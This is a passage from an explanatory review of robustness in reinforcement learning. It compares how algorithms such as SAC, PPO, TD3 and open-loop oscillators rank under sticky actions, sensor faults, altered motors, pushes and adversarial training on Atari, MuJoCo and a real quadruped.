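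Every algorithm trained again with sticky actions, so these reversals are between algorithms trained on two versions of a game, not between finished policies that were later disturbed. The Brute could therefore adapt, and the version in this experiment estimated the probabilities of different outcomes. But when the same actions can lead to different histories, an algorithm that treats each history as a separate case rarely meets the same case twice.

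Machado and colleagues also reproduce an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone (2015) on 61 games with HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks. Networks evolved without randomness did better in the deterministic games than those evolved with random disturbances, but they performed poorly when several mild forms of randomness were added. Under the same conditions, performance dropped less for the networks evolved with disturbances.

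Varying only the start of the game is a weaker safeguard. A common method begins each episode with 0 to 30 frames of doing nothing. That defeats a single memorised sequence, but the game remains deterministic afterwards, so an algorithm like the Brute can store a separate solution for each of the 31 starts. In Freeway, the waiting has no effect. Replacing some actions with random ones prevents memorisation, but it can also ruin a competent player's game. In Q\*bert, for example, one wrong move can send the character off the pyramid.

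Machado and colleagues built sticky actions into a new version of the environment, proposed them as the standard for both training and testing, and published scores for DQN and Sarsa on 60 games. They compared these scores with earlier published results and found that the two algorithms scored lower in only three games. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, still describes sticky actions, especially when combined with the random waiting period, as a way to avoid trivial open-loop solutions. *STORI* (2025) adds several other types of randomness to games such as Breakout and Boxing.

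Test setups still vary, though. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that most research with sticky actions still gives each algorithm a reduced, game-specific list of useful joystick positions, which should make the games easier. Castro notes that two widely used software libraries end an episode by default when the player loses a life, while two others don't. Two papers that both report sticky-action scores may therefore have used different tasks.

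### Oscillators on the MuJoCo tasks

The standard MuJoCo locomotion tasks have no counterpart to sticky actions. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2024), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested how far a controller could get on five of them by moving each joint in a fixed rhythm. The desired angle of joint i at time t is

q_i(t) = a_i · sin(θ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i,

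where a_i is the size of the swing, b_i its centre and φ_i its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ_i advances at a rate ω_swing while the sine is positive and ω_stance otherwise, so a leg can swing forward quickly and push back slowly. All joints share these two rates. No sensor reading appears in the formula, and a programmer could compute every desired angle before the episode begins.

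Raffin and colleagues fitted the constants with CMA-ES, a search method that draws a batch of candidate settings (here 30), runs each one, and shifts the next batch towards those with the highest returns. The search needs only the total return of each episode. For Hopper, it has to find seven numbers: three swing sizes, two relative timings and the two rates. Augmented random search (ARS), which comes from Mania, Guy and Recht's *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, adjusts a linear policy by trying random changes. Across the five tasks, the oscillators have on average 7 times fewer parameters than ARS, 800 times fewer than PPO and 27,000 times fewer than SAC.

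Raffin and colleagues trained each learning algorithm for one million steps with ten seeds. They mostly kept the published settings but tuned the discount factor for Swimmer, a jointed body with two motors that moves through a fluid. The table gives average returns, including the oscillators' returns at the same training budget and at three times that budget.

| Task | SAC | PPO | DDPG | ARS | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple budget |
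|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

At equal budgets, the oscillators came first on Swimmer and lost to SAC on the other four tasks. They beat PPO on three of the five. Raffin and colleagues describe the oscillators' overall performance as comparable to PPO's and favourable against DDPG and ARS. PPO's entries for Hopper and Walker2d are identical, including the standard error. This may be a copying mistake, so one of those comparisons is doubtful.

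Some of these scores overstate how well the controllers move, because the survival bonus alone is worth about 1,000 points over a full episode on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. An oscillating Hopper that lasted the whole episode and scored 1,241 would have moved at about 0.24 metres per second, against roughly 3 for SAC. On Ant, PPO scored less than the survival bonus alone, so outscoring PPO there is weak evidence of good walking. HalfCheetah has no such bonus, and 2,400 points correspond to an average speed of about 2.4 metres per second, so the oscillators run, but at less than a quarter of SAC's speed.

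Raffin and colleagues also removed parts of the formula to see which ones each task needed. Using one rate for the whole cycle made little difference on Ant and Swimmer and slightly raised the return on HalfCheetah, but the return on Hopper fell from 1,241 to 986. Without separate timings for the joints, the return on Swimmer fell from 356 to −82. On Walker2d, the policy still earned 1,484 of its 1,508 points with one rate and all joints moving in sync, so a policy could collect much of the reward there without anything resembling normal walking.

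### Sensor faults and pushes

Raffin and colleagues then disturbed the trained policies in four ways. They added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.25 or 0.5, to the first reading in the observation, which is a position. They replaced that reading with zero to imitate a dead sensor, and with a constant five to imitate a stuck one. They also pushed the robot in a random direction with a force of 5 newtons, with a 5 per cent chance at each step, or about 50 pushes per episode.

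SAC's return fell rapidly under the noise and the sensor failures. PPO and ARS were the most robust of the learning algorithms, but they also lost return. None of the sensor faults affected the oscillators, which did worse only when pushed.

The oscillators never read a sensor, so their result under sensor faults was certain before the test. Their return J(π, δ) equals J(π, 0) for every fault size δ, which makes their robustness curve flat. A controller that sent no commands at all would have an equally flat curve. The test is useful for measuring how far the other policies fall. SAC drops below the equal-budget oscillators only after losing 53 per cent of its return on Walker2d, 69 per cent on Hopper, 73 per cent on Ant or 77 per cent on HalfCheetah, so a rapid fall does not by itself reverse the ranking. On Swimmer, SAC scored below the oscillators even without faults.

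Pushes are different because they move the body itself. After a push, the oscillators send the same desired angles they would have sent without it, even if the robot is leaning or out of step. The robot recovers only if its mechanics happen to bring the body back into rhythm. A policy with feedback can change its commands, but its training may not have taught it a useful change. The pushes here were also gentle compared with the 60 newtons that Chen and colleagues applied to Hopper, so this test provides little evidence about recovery from strong pushes.

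The immunity to sensor faults has a limit too. Something has to turn a desired angle into a motor torque, and Raffin and colleagues used a proportional-derivative (PD) controller for this:

torque = k_p · (desired angle − actual angle) − k_d · angular velocity.

The PD controller acts like a damped spring that pulls each joint towards its desired angle, and it reads the joint's actual angle and velocity at every step. Raffin and colleagues treat it as part of the environment because real robots usually accept position commands. The sensor faults affected only the observation passed to the policy. On a real robot, a broken joint sensor would disturb the PD controller and so the oscillators' gait.

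Raffin and colleagues also trained SAC with noise of standard deviation 0.2 on the first reading. The resulting policy learned to ignore that reading and performed much better under the faults. Together with the oscillators' scores, this suggests that doing well on these tasks doesn't require the reading, although ordinary SAC had come to depend on it. Training in a noise-free simulator doesn't discourage this dependence, because relying on a redundant sensor there doesn't lower the return. The weakness therefore came at least partly from the training conditions, and a small change to them reduced it without removing feedback or replacing the algorithm.

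### The elastic quadruped

The same paper also reports a reversal on hardware. The robot has four legs, is about the size of a cat, and has eight joints, with a spring between each motor and the part it moves. Raffin and colleagues trained SAC and the oscillators for one million steps each in PyBullet, another physics simulator. The simulation included the springs but not the motors' dynamics. The reward was forward distance over five seconds. They then ran the trained controllers on the physical robot for ten episodes.

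| Controller | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the robot (m/s) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Oscillators | 0.55 | 0.36 | 65% |

In five seconds, SAC moved the robot about 20 centimetres and the oscillators moved it 1.8 metres. The oscillators' speed, 0.36 metres per second, is the fastest walking gait on record for this robot, according to Raffin and colleagues. The standard errors are 0.03 or less, so chance variation between episodes cannot explain the reversal. However, those errors measure variation between runs of a trained controller, not between training runs of SAC.

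Raffin and colleagues attribute SAC's failure to rapidly changing commands, which produced jerky motion on the robot and could have damaged its motors. SAC sent 60 commands per second, so it could command up to 30 back-and-forth cycles per second, while the search range for the oscillators stopped at two. A simulator without motor dynamics does little to penalize commands that a real motor cannot follow. Both controllers commanded joint positions in this experiment, so the PD controller doesn't explain the difference, though it might on the MuJoCo tasks.

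But the two controllers differed in both smoothness and feedback, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. A policy that used its sensors but could only send smooth commands might have beaten both controllers. The oscillators also benefited from their designers' knowledge that walking is periodic.

Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out the usual preparations for hardware. They did not use domain randomisation, which trains a policy on many versions of the simulator with varied physical parameters, or add penalties for jerky commands to the reward. Their result is good evidence that SAC's lead in simulation did not carry over to hardware when SAC was trained without these preparations, but it doesn't show how SAC would have done with them.

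### Whether the tasks require feedback

An open-loop score is a lower bound on the best score possible without sensors. If oscillators score 2,400 on HalfCheetah, another policy's score of 2,400 is no evidence that it uses feedback. A higher score doesn't prove that it does either, because a better open-loop controller might match it. Tripling the search budget alone raised the lower bound to 4,003.

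The oscillators still had the PD controller to correct their joints, so their scores don't establish that the tasks need no feedback. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that one system can combine control with and without feedback at different levels, as when a lower-level controller uses feedback to follow a fixed, planned flight path. Oscillators that generated torques directly would be a stricter test. Raffin and colleagues think this may be possible, since the torques in their experiments looked periodic, but they left it for later work.

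Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024), in *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, ran a stricter test on Ant and HalfCheetah. Their method learns one fixed list of actions for the whole episode. During training, it runs the list, uses the recorded states to estimate how a small change in each action would affect the rest of the episode, and adjusts the actions to increase the return. The finished controller replays the list without observing the robot. Over 100 steps, with random starting states and 20 seeds, its return was comparable to SAC's. They report that the method also works over longer episodes.

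They also recorded the actions of SAC's policy in one episode and replayed them in another without feedback. The physics is deterministic, so any loss of return comes from the different starting state. This tests a given policy more directly than a comparison with oscillators, because it measures how much of that policy's return depends on observing the robot's state. It still doesn't settle whether the task requires feedback, because a policy trained with sensors may depend on corrections that a well-chosen fixed sequence wouldn't need.

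Ant and HalfCheetah also favour controllers without feedback because their rules for ending an episode are more forgiving than Hopper's. Eberhard and colleagues expect fixed action sequences to work when disturbances are small and the system is stable, and to fail at tasks such as balancing a pendulum upright or following a path in noisy conditions. The evidence for Hopper is weaker because it rests on the gap between the oscillators' 1,241 points, or 2,056 with the larger budget, and SAC's 4,039. That gap does not show whether SAC's advantage comes from feedback or from a faster gait that a richer open-loop controller could also produce.

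*Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (2023), by contrast, concluded that feedback was important for correcting a legged robot's behaviour. It compared policies with open-loop replays of their own joint movements in ten scenarios across three tasks. The replayed movements were typically more stable when they came from policies trained on only the most important sensor readings, so a gait's need for correction may depend partly on how the policy learned it.

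Open-loop controllers probably succeed largely because the benchmarks cover a narrow range of conditions. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) had already criticised these tasks for starting the robot from very similar states, and found that linear policies were competitive on most of them. A linear policy uses feedback, but only through a weighted sum of sensor readings. If the robot rarely leaves a small set of movements, a very simple rule may be enough to keep it there.

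A controller with adjustable feedback would give a more precise answer than a choice between all and none. *Sim-to-Real* (2018) describes one for a four-legged robot, in which a learned policy adds corrections to a fixed rhythmic gait:

command = fixed signal(t) + correction(sensor readings).

The designer limits how much the policy can correct the open-loop gait. Setting the limits to zero leaves only that gait, while widening them and removing the fixed signal gives the policy full control. Retraining at several settings and plotting the return with and without pushes would show how much feedback each task rewards and how much the robot needs to stay upright.

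## Standard algorithms compared under perturbation in simulation

Benchmark tables mostly compare SAC, TD3, PPO and their relatives, all of which use sensor readings at every step. Some studies that perturb these algorithms can't show a ranking reversal between trained policies, because they either retrain the algorithms under the perturbation or report only the share of return each one lost.

### Disturbed motor commands

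The clearest reversal comes from *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, which changed the strength of each joint's motor. If the policy sends command a_i to joint i, the joint receives

a_i′ = (1 + δ_i) · a_i,

where δ_i stays fixed for the whole episode. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, δ_i lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so a motor can be up to 30 per cent too weak or too strong. On Ant the limit is 50 per cent.

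In the random condition, every episode has a new set of δ values. In the adversarial condition, a method called differential evolution searches for the combination that lowers a policy's return the most. It starts with a batch of random combinations (90 for HalfCheetah), mixes them to produce new ones, keeps whichever of the old and new versions lowers the return more, and repeats this for 30 generations. The result approximates the policy's worst-case return.

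The table gives average returns over 1,000 test episodes for the three algorithms that trained in the ordinary way.

| Task | Algorithm | Normal motors | Random changes | Adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | TD3 | 3,439 | 2,706 | 487 |
| Hopper | SAC | 3,148 | 1,945 | 445 |
| Hopper | PPO | 2,529 | 1,456 | 346 |
| HalfCheetah | SAC | 7,664 | 5,610 | 2,841 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 | 7,076 | 5,801 | 3,713 |
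| HalfCheetah | PPO | 6,822 | 6,579 | 5,985 |
| Ant | SAC | 6,070 | 4,226 | 942 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,698 | 4,975 | 2,654 |
| Ant | TD3 | 5,154 | 3,349 | 685 |

On HalfCheetah, both kinds of change reversed the ranking (Kendall's τ = −1), moving SAC from first to last and PPO from last to first. PPO kept 88 per cent of its return under the adversarial changes, while SAC kept 37 per cent. On Ant, PPO overtook SAC and TD3 stayed last. On Hopper, the ranking never changed, but the adversarial scores are all less than half of what a motionless Hopper would earn, so the adversarial ranking is little evidence of how well each algorithm controls the robot.

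The HalfCheetah reversal is far too large to come from chance variation between test episodes, but it may reflect the particular policies tested rather than the algorithms. TD3's returns on Hopper had a standard deviation of only 2 points, which suggests that all 1,000 episodes used a single trained policy. The nominal scores also differ from those in other studies. SAC scored 7,664 on HalfCheetah after more than three million training steps, while Raffin and colleagues' SAC reached 10,538 after one million. PPO scored 6,822 here and 1,770 in their experiment. Since two versions of the same algorithm differ this much, another implementation could easily produce a different order under perturbation.

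The same experiment included three offline algorithms, which learn from a fixed set of recordings instead of trying out commands. BCQ and TD3+BC keep the policy close to the recorded commands, and IQL estimates returns without relying on commands outside the recordings. Trained on an expert's HalfCheetah recordings, all three scored between 9,300 and 11,800 with normal motors, well ahead of SAC, TD3 and PPO. Under the adversarial changes they scored between 244 and 1,227 and took the last three places. Of the 15 pairs among the six algorithms, the adversarial changes reversed 13, which gives a τ of about −0.73, while the random changes reversed only four.

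Another comparison changed only the recordings that the offline algorithms learned from, which came from either an expert or a partly trained "medium" policy. Three algorithms and three tasks gave nine pairs. In all nine, the policy that learned from the expert scored higher with normal motors and lower under the adversarial changes. Under random changes, the order reversed in only three pairs, all on Ant.

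The paper attributes the difference to the wider range of states and commands in the medium recordings. A slower gait might also be easier to sustain, since the medium policies had only about half the return of the expert ones on HalfCheetah. That explanation works less well for Ant, where learning from medium recordings reduced the average nominal return by 11 per cent, from 4,467 to 3,980, but raised the average return under adversarial changes from −1,280 to 1,711. The wider range of the recordings therefore probably accounts for part of the improvement.

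Reversals also depend on how a disturbance changes over time. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, tested this on cart-pole, a much simpler task in which a controller balances a pole by sliding a cart back and forth. They compared PPO and SAC with RARL and RAP, which train against one or several adversaries that push the system. After training, they added five shapes of disturbance:

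- white noise, which varies randomly at every time step;
- a step, which begins suddenly and lasts until the end of the episode;
- an impulse, which lasts for two time steps;
- a sawtooth wave, which climbs steadily and then drops back at once;
- a triangle wave, which climbs and falls at the same rate.

They added each shape separately to the motor command, to the sensor readings, and to the physics as a force on the top of the pole. Each time step earned a reward of exp(−cost), where the cost grows with motor effort and distance from the target position. They divided each episode's total reward by its actual length and averaged the results over 25 episodes. This scoring penalizes early falls less than Hopper's does, because a pole that drops early doesn't lose the reward for the rest of a full-length episode.

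When disturbances were added to the motor command, the best algorithm depended on the shape of the disturbance. SAC scored highest under small steps but failed quickly as the step grew, while PPO's score remained almost ideal up to 5 newtons, so their robustness curves crossed. PPO also kept the most return under a sawtooth, where SAC was among the weaker algorithms. RAP had the highest average under white noise by a small margin, but it tolerated smaller impulses than the other three algorithms.

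The study is an early demonstration that the curves of standard algorithms can cross, but its ranking of them shouldn't be applied to walking robots, because cart-pole has one motor and four state variables and doesn't involve repeated contact with the ground.

### Comparisons based on percentage losses

Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024), in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, covered more tasks and training runs. They trained PPO, DDPG, TD3, SAC and TRPO (an older relative of PPO) on Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker, with six seeds and 100 test episodes for each. Their simpler perturbations changed either the sensor readings or the motor commands by a percentage of their range or current value. The change could have the same sign as the original value, the opposite sign or a random sign.

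They measured robustness as the percentage change in return:

ΔR% = 100 × (perturbed return − nominal return) / nominal return.

Across these perturbations, SAC and TD3 lost the smallest share of their return at every size tested. DDPG lost the most, largely because of its results on Ant. With Ant excluded, TRPO lost the most.

In terms of such percentages, B overtakes an algorithm A that started ahead only when

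(share A keeps) / (share B keeps) < (B's nominal return) / (A's nominal return).

This condition can be hard to meet. For SAC and PPO on HalfCheetah, the right-hand side is 0.17 using Raffin and colleagues' nominal returns, so SAC would have to lose more than 83 per cent of its return to fall behind, even if PPO lost nothing. SAC and TD3 are usually among the higher scorers on these tasks. If they also lose the smallest share of their return, most nominal rankings with one of them at the top should hold. Liu and colleagues' results on simple perturbations are therefore mild evidence against frequent reversals, though they fit poorly with the HalfCheetah result for altered motors.

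Percentages can also make weak algorithms look especially fragile. DDPG earned only 265 points on Ant in Raffin and colleagues' experiment. A drop of 530 points from there would be a 200 per cent loss, whereas the same drop from SAC's 4,514 would be a 12 per cent loss. DDPG's poor result on Ant in Liu and colleagues' study may have a similar cause.

In Ant, changes that opposed the direction of the motor commands, and so weakened them, unexpectedly raised the return of most algorithms. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policies had not converged to the best available. Since Ant's reward penalizes large commands, a policy that drives its motors too hard can gain from weaker motors. Such a policy was already below the Pareto front, so its improvement is not evidence for or against a tradeoff between return and robustness.

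The algorithms' ranking changed when the attacker could read the policy's neural network. Liu and colleagues perturbed the motor commands with an attack that follows the gradient of the policy's own estimates, either of returns or of action probabilities, to find the most damaging change. SAC had been among the most robust algorithms under simple perturbations, but it lost a large part of its return under this attack, even when the permitted change was small. Liu and colleagues found this surprising and left the cause open.

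One possible explanation is that the attack wasn't equally strong against every algorithm. SAC's critics estimate the return that follows each possible command, which is the information an attacker needs. PPO's critic estimates only how good a state is, so the attacker has less direct guidance. SAC's loss could therefore partly reflect the quality of its critics. This test suits an engineer worried about an attacker with access to the network, but it doesn't compare the algorithms under the same disturbance.

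### Sensor noise

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, sensor errors and command errors produced robustness curves with different shapes. On HalfCheetah, the largest losses from sensor errors came within the first 10 per cent of perturbation size, and the curves then flattened. Command errors of up to 5 per cent did little damage, but losses accelerated as the errors grew. Across the tasks, sensor errors tended to hurt more than command errors up to about 50 per cent, and less above that. Testing both at one small size would therefore suggest that the algorithms are sensitive to sensor errors but robust to command errors, while testing at a large size could suggest the opposite.

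DDPG and TD3 were the most sensitive to sensor errors that the attacker chose using the network's gradients. TD3 did well against simple sensor noise, however, and it still ranks as the most robust of the five algorithms in Liu and colleagues' overall average. The differences between the algorithms became less extreme when Liu and colleagues removed the Ant environment.

On cart-pole, the shape of the sensor error mattered more than the algorithm. Glossop and colleagues found that a brief impulse had no significant effect on any of the four algorithms, even at very high values, while sawtooth and triangle waves rapidly drove all four scores towards zero. PPO did best under strong white noise, by a small margin, and had the best overall result under a lasting step. The test could barely rank the controllers when all of them survived or all of them failed.

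In Robust Gymnasium, Gu and colleagues tested PPO and SAC on HalfCheetah, adding Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the sensor readings or the motor commands. The errors were present either during both training and testing or only during testing. Returns fell quickly as the errors grew, particularly when training had not included them. The results don't settle which algorithm performs better, and Gu and colleagues, who plot the curves for the two separately, don't rank them.

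They also had a large language model choose the sensor errors for a PPO policy on Ant. The model was given a description of the task and the current state and reward, and its errors lowered the return more than uniform random errors between 0.2 and 0.8. More frequent errors caused larger drops. These tests used only PPO, so they don't compare algorithms, but they are another case in which chosen errors did more damage than random ones.

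*ARCUS-H*, a self-published 2026 post on the Hugging Face discussion forum, makes the most dramatic claim about sensor noise. It describes 979,200 test episodes with 51 policy configurations, 12 tasks and eight algorithms. It reports that under the same sensor noise, SAC policies "collapsed" in 92.5 per cent of cases and TD3 policies in 61.0 per cent. An earlier pilot gave similar rates of 90.2 and 61.1 per cent. The post also reports a correlation of only 0.24 between nominal return and a stability score that combines several kinds of stress.

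The post links to its code but cites no paper, and some of its figures are inconsistent. The headline gives the share of variation in stability explained by return as 3.7 per cent, but the text gives 5.7 per cent. The second figure matches the square of the reported correlation, 0.24, while the first would require a correlation of about 0.19. The post also reports that 87 per cent of policies rank differently on stability than on return, with an average shift of 74.4 places. If the ranking covers the 255 policy-level observations behind the correlation, two unrelated rankings would differ by 85 places on average, and only about one observation would keep its place by chance. The reported 13 per cent that kept their place, or about 33 observations, is hard to reconcile with such a large average shift unless many observations were tied.

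Even if all the figures were right, a low correlation between return and stability would not amount to a ranking reversal, because the two scores measure different things. The collapse rates are more relevant to the choice between SAC and TD3. But the post doesn't define a collapse or give the returns before and after the noise, so readers can't tell whether TD3 finished ahead. Its finding agrees with Raffin and colleagues' observation that SAC's return fell rapidly under sensor noise. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found SAC and TD3 similarly robust to simple noise, with six seeds per algorithm and a published method. Until someone reproduces the post's rates, they are best treated as a reason to rerun the comparison.

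### Pushes and changed physics

On cart-pole, the algorithms differed less under forces on the top of the pole than under disturbances to the motor command. Under white noise, all four scores fell almost together. RARL did slightly better under a lasting step and a small sawtooth wave, and PPO did best under a brief impulse. Glossop and colleagues concluded that the two methods with built-in adversaries performed about as well as ordinary PPO and SAC, so there was little difference in ranking for these forces to reverse.

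*Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) tests several newer algorithms that often outscore SAC, most of which change how SAC estimates future return. REDQ trains many critics and uses the lowest estimate from a random few. BAC also draws on past actions that turned out well, to keep its estimates from being too low. RE-SAC, the paper's own method, uses a group of critics and accounts for how much they disagree. Zhang and colleagues ran these three and ordinary SAC on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant while varying body mass, body inertia or joint damping, with five seeds for each combination.

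The paper gives average ranks for the changed physics, where 1 is best. The "fixed physics" column below applies the same calculation to the paper's returns for the four tasks with unchanged physics.

| Algorithm | Fixed physics | Mass | Inertia | Damping | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDQ | 2.00 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 3.75 | 3.08 |
| BAC | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| RE-SAC | 2.75 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.67 |
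| SAC | 3.00 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 2.42 |

REDQ falls from first to last and SAC rises from last to second, but REDQ's original lead was small. On Hopper, REDQ scored 604, SAC 600 and BAC 593, with standard deviations between 46 and 99 across seeds. If REDQ and SAC had swapped places there, REDQ would have tied with BAC for first place overall. One of the twelve combinations of task and change, HalfCheetah with altered mass, uses only two seeds because extreme masses produced invalid results in the other three.

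A more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues almost certainly retrained the algorithms under the changed physics. They don't say so outright, but they count 240 runs, from three kinds of change, four algorithms, four tasks and five seeds. Training in the fixed simulator and only testing under the changes would have taken just 80 training runs. The sweep also extends an earlier experiment in which gravity changed throughout training. The average ranks therefore measure how well each algorithm learns when the physics varies, not how well its trained policies perform on a heavier robot.

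In the gravity experiment, gravity changed every 20,000 steps over 8 million training steps, ranging from a thousandth of its normal strength to a thousand times it. On Ant, the ranking of the eight algorithms was uncorrelated with their ranking under fixed gravity, with exactly half of the 28 pairs changing order (Kendall's τ = 0). BAC fell from first to sixth, while DSAC, which estimates the whole distribution of returns and not just the average, rose from seventh to first. On HalfCheetah, 11 of the 28 pairs changed order. SAC-N, which always uses the lowest estimate among its critics, fell from a close third with 19,133 points under fixed gravity to seventh with 351 under changing gravity.

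Those comparisons are weaker than they look, because the two experiments probably differed in more than gravity. On Hopper, TD3 averaged 498 points with fixed gravity and 2,061 with changing gravity, and REDQ rose from 604 to 1,895. Extreme changes in gravity are unlikely to make hopping so much more rewarding. Part of the change in rankings may therefore come from some other difference between the experiments.

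The ranking under changing gravity also depends on whether one averages returns over all gravity levels or only the worst ones. On Ant, DSAC had the highest average over 40 levels, at 4,642, but averaged only 383 over the worst quarter of them. RE-SAC had the highest worst-quarter average, at 1,208, and averaged 3,866 overall. SAC was close to RE-SAC on both measures, with 1,093 over the worst quarter and 3,912 overall.

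### SAC's entropy bonus and its mixed record

SAC's robustness varied across these studies. It lost its lead when the motors changed strength, and it failed earlier than PPO under growing steps on cart-pole. Yet it was among the most robust algorithms in Liu and colleagues' tests with simple perturbations. Researchers have attributed both kinds of result to SAC's bonus for random commands. Liu and colleagues suggest that the bonus works like training with disturbances, because the policy has to cope with its own random commands. *ARCUS-H* instead asserts that the bonus makes SAC more sensitive to noisy readings. Neither source varied the bonus to test its explanation.

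There is a theoretical reason to expect some benefit. Eysenbach and Levine proved that training with this kind of bonus maximizes a lower bound on a robust objective, for certain changes to the reward and to the dynamics. The bonus is proportional to the policy's entropy,

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

which is zero if the policy always chooses the same action and greatest if it chooses all actions equally often. Algorithms that use such a bonus are called maximum-entropy methods.

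A single decision between n actions is enough to show how the reward part works. Suppose that action a nominally earns r(a), and an adversary may replace r with any other reward r̃ that satisfies

(1/n) · Σ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ 1.

The adversary can lower the reward for some actions, but it must then raise the reward for others. It moves after seeing the policy, so it lowers the reward where the policy acts most often. To find its best choice, write r̃(a) = r(a) − log(n·u(a)), which turns the constraint into Σ u(a) ≤ 1. The expected reward is then the nominal one minus log n minus Σ π(a) log u(a). Since the adversary wants this to be as low as possible, it makes Σ π(a) log u(a) as large as possible, and the best choice is u = π. The worst-case reward is therefore

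min over r̃ of E[r̃(a)] = E[r(a)] + H(π) − log n.

The term log n is the same for every policy, so maximizing nominal reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximizing the worst-case reward over this set. A larger entropy weight corresponds to a larger set.

With two actions that earn 1 and 0.8, a policy that always takes the first earns 1 nominally. The adversary can cut that reward by almost log 2, or 0.69, if it raises the reward for the unused action enough, so the worst case is about 0.31. A policy that picks between the actions by a fair coin toss earns 0.9 both nominally and in the worst case, so the adversary reverses the ranking of the two policies. The policy with the highest sum of reward and entropy takes the first action 55 per cent of the time and has a slightly better worst case, about 0.905.

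The result for changed dynamics is a bound rather than an exact equality, and it uses a modified reward that ordinary SAC does not optimize. The proof does not cover sensor noise, which changes the information the policy acts on but leaves the physics and the reward unchanged. The proof is therefore compatible with high collapse rates for SAC under sensor noise and gives no reason to expect SAC to do well there.

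Altered motors are closer to what the proof covers, because a stronger or weaker motor changes how the robot moves after a given command. But SAC's fall from first to last on HalfCheetah doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only a limited set of changes and may not extend to motors that are 30 per cent too strong. The proof's lower bound on SAC's worst-case return may be far below what SAC achieves, and it doesn't rule out a higher return for PPO. Researchers also often switch off the randomness in SAC's commands when they test it, but the guarantee applies to the policy with that randomness included.

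An experimenter could separate these explanations by training SAC with several weights on the entropy bonus, keeping everything else fixed, and testing each set of policies with altered motors and with noisy sensors. If the bonus helps against changed dynamics and hurts under sensor noise, policies trained with a larger weight would lose return more slowly as the motor changes grow and more quickly as the sensor noise grows.

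## Whether training for robustness lowers unperturbed return

SAC, TD3 and PPO normally train without disturbances, so adding disturbances during training is an obvious way to make their policies more robust. If a policy is on the Pareto front between nominal return and robustness, making it more robust must lower its nominal return. But most training runs stop short of the front, so there is room to improve both.

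In the earlier model, a policy's nominal return is c + t and its perturbed return is c − t. Suppose that robust training changes the policy's general competence c by u and reduces t, the extent to which it trades robustness for speed, by v. The nominal return then changes by u − v and the perturbed return by u + v, which allows three outcomes:

- If u is greater than v, both returns rise.
- If u lies between −v and v, the policy gains robustness and loses nominal return.
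- If u is below −v, both returns fall.

Goyal and Grand-Clement's robust policy for the healthcare problem had the middle outcome. They compared exact optima, so the robust policy could not have a higher nominal return than the nominal one. A neural-network policy trained for nominal return may not be optimal, so robust training could produce one with a higher nominal return.

### An adversary that pushes the robot

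Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called RARL that trains two policies together. One controls the robot. The other, the adversary, observes the same state and applies forces to chosen points on the robot's body. The adversary's reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed. If R(μ, ν) is the robot's return when it follows policy μ and the adversary follows policy ν, the aim is to find

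max over μ of min over ν of R(μ, ν).

Solving this exactly would take far too long, so RARL alternates between the two policies:

1. Start both policies with random parameters.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run episodes, and adjust the robot's policy to raise its return.
3. Hold the robot's policy fixed, run new episodes, and adjust the adversary to lower that return.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The adversary has to keep learning because the robot's policy could otherwise adapt to one pattern of pushes. The limit on the adversary's force sets the difficulty. If the limit is zero, RARL is the same as ordinary training. If it is very high, the adversary can always stop the robot, and learning becomes unstable.

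Pinto and colleagues intended the forces to stand in for errors in the simulated physics. Extra friction, for example, acts like a force at the foot that opposes its motion. On Hopper, the adversary could push only on the foot. It learned to push horizontally against the motion while the foot was in the air. When the foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed against gravity, reducing friction as a slippery floor would.

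They used TRPO to update both policies, and compared RARL with TRPO alone over 50 seeds per task. Without any disturbance, RARL had the higher average return on HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d. The best single policy from each method gives a less uniform result:

| Task | Best TRPO policy | Best RARL policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 | +7% |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 | +8% |
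| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 | −0.7% |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 | −1% |
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

On Hopper and Swimmer, RARL had the higher average return but the lower maximum. Its returns on Hopper also varied much less between seeds. An engineer training a single Hopper policy would probably have got a higher nominal return with RARL, but one who trained 50 and kept the best would not have.

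Pinto and colleagues then tested the policies with a torso mass or friction that differed from its training value. RARL's policies kept more of their return than TRPO's. When both values changed on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL's policies scored higher for most combinations. The researchers left Swimmer out of these tests because mass and friction hardly affect it.

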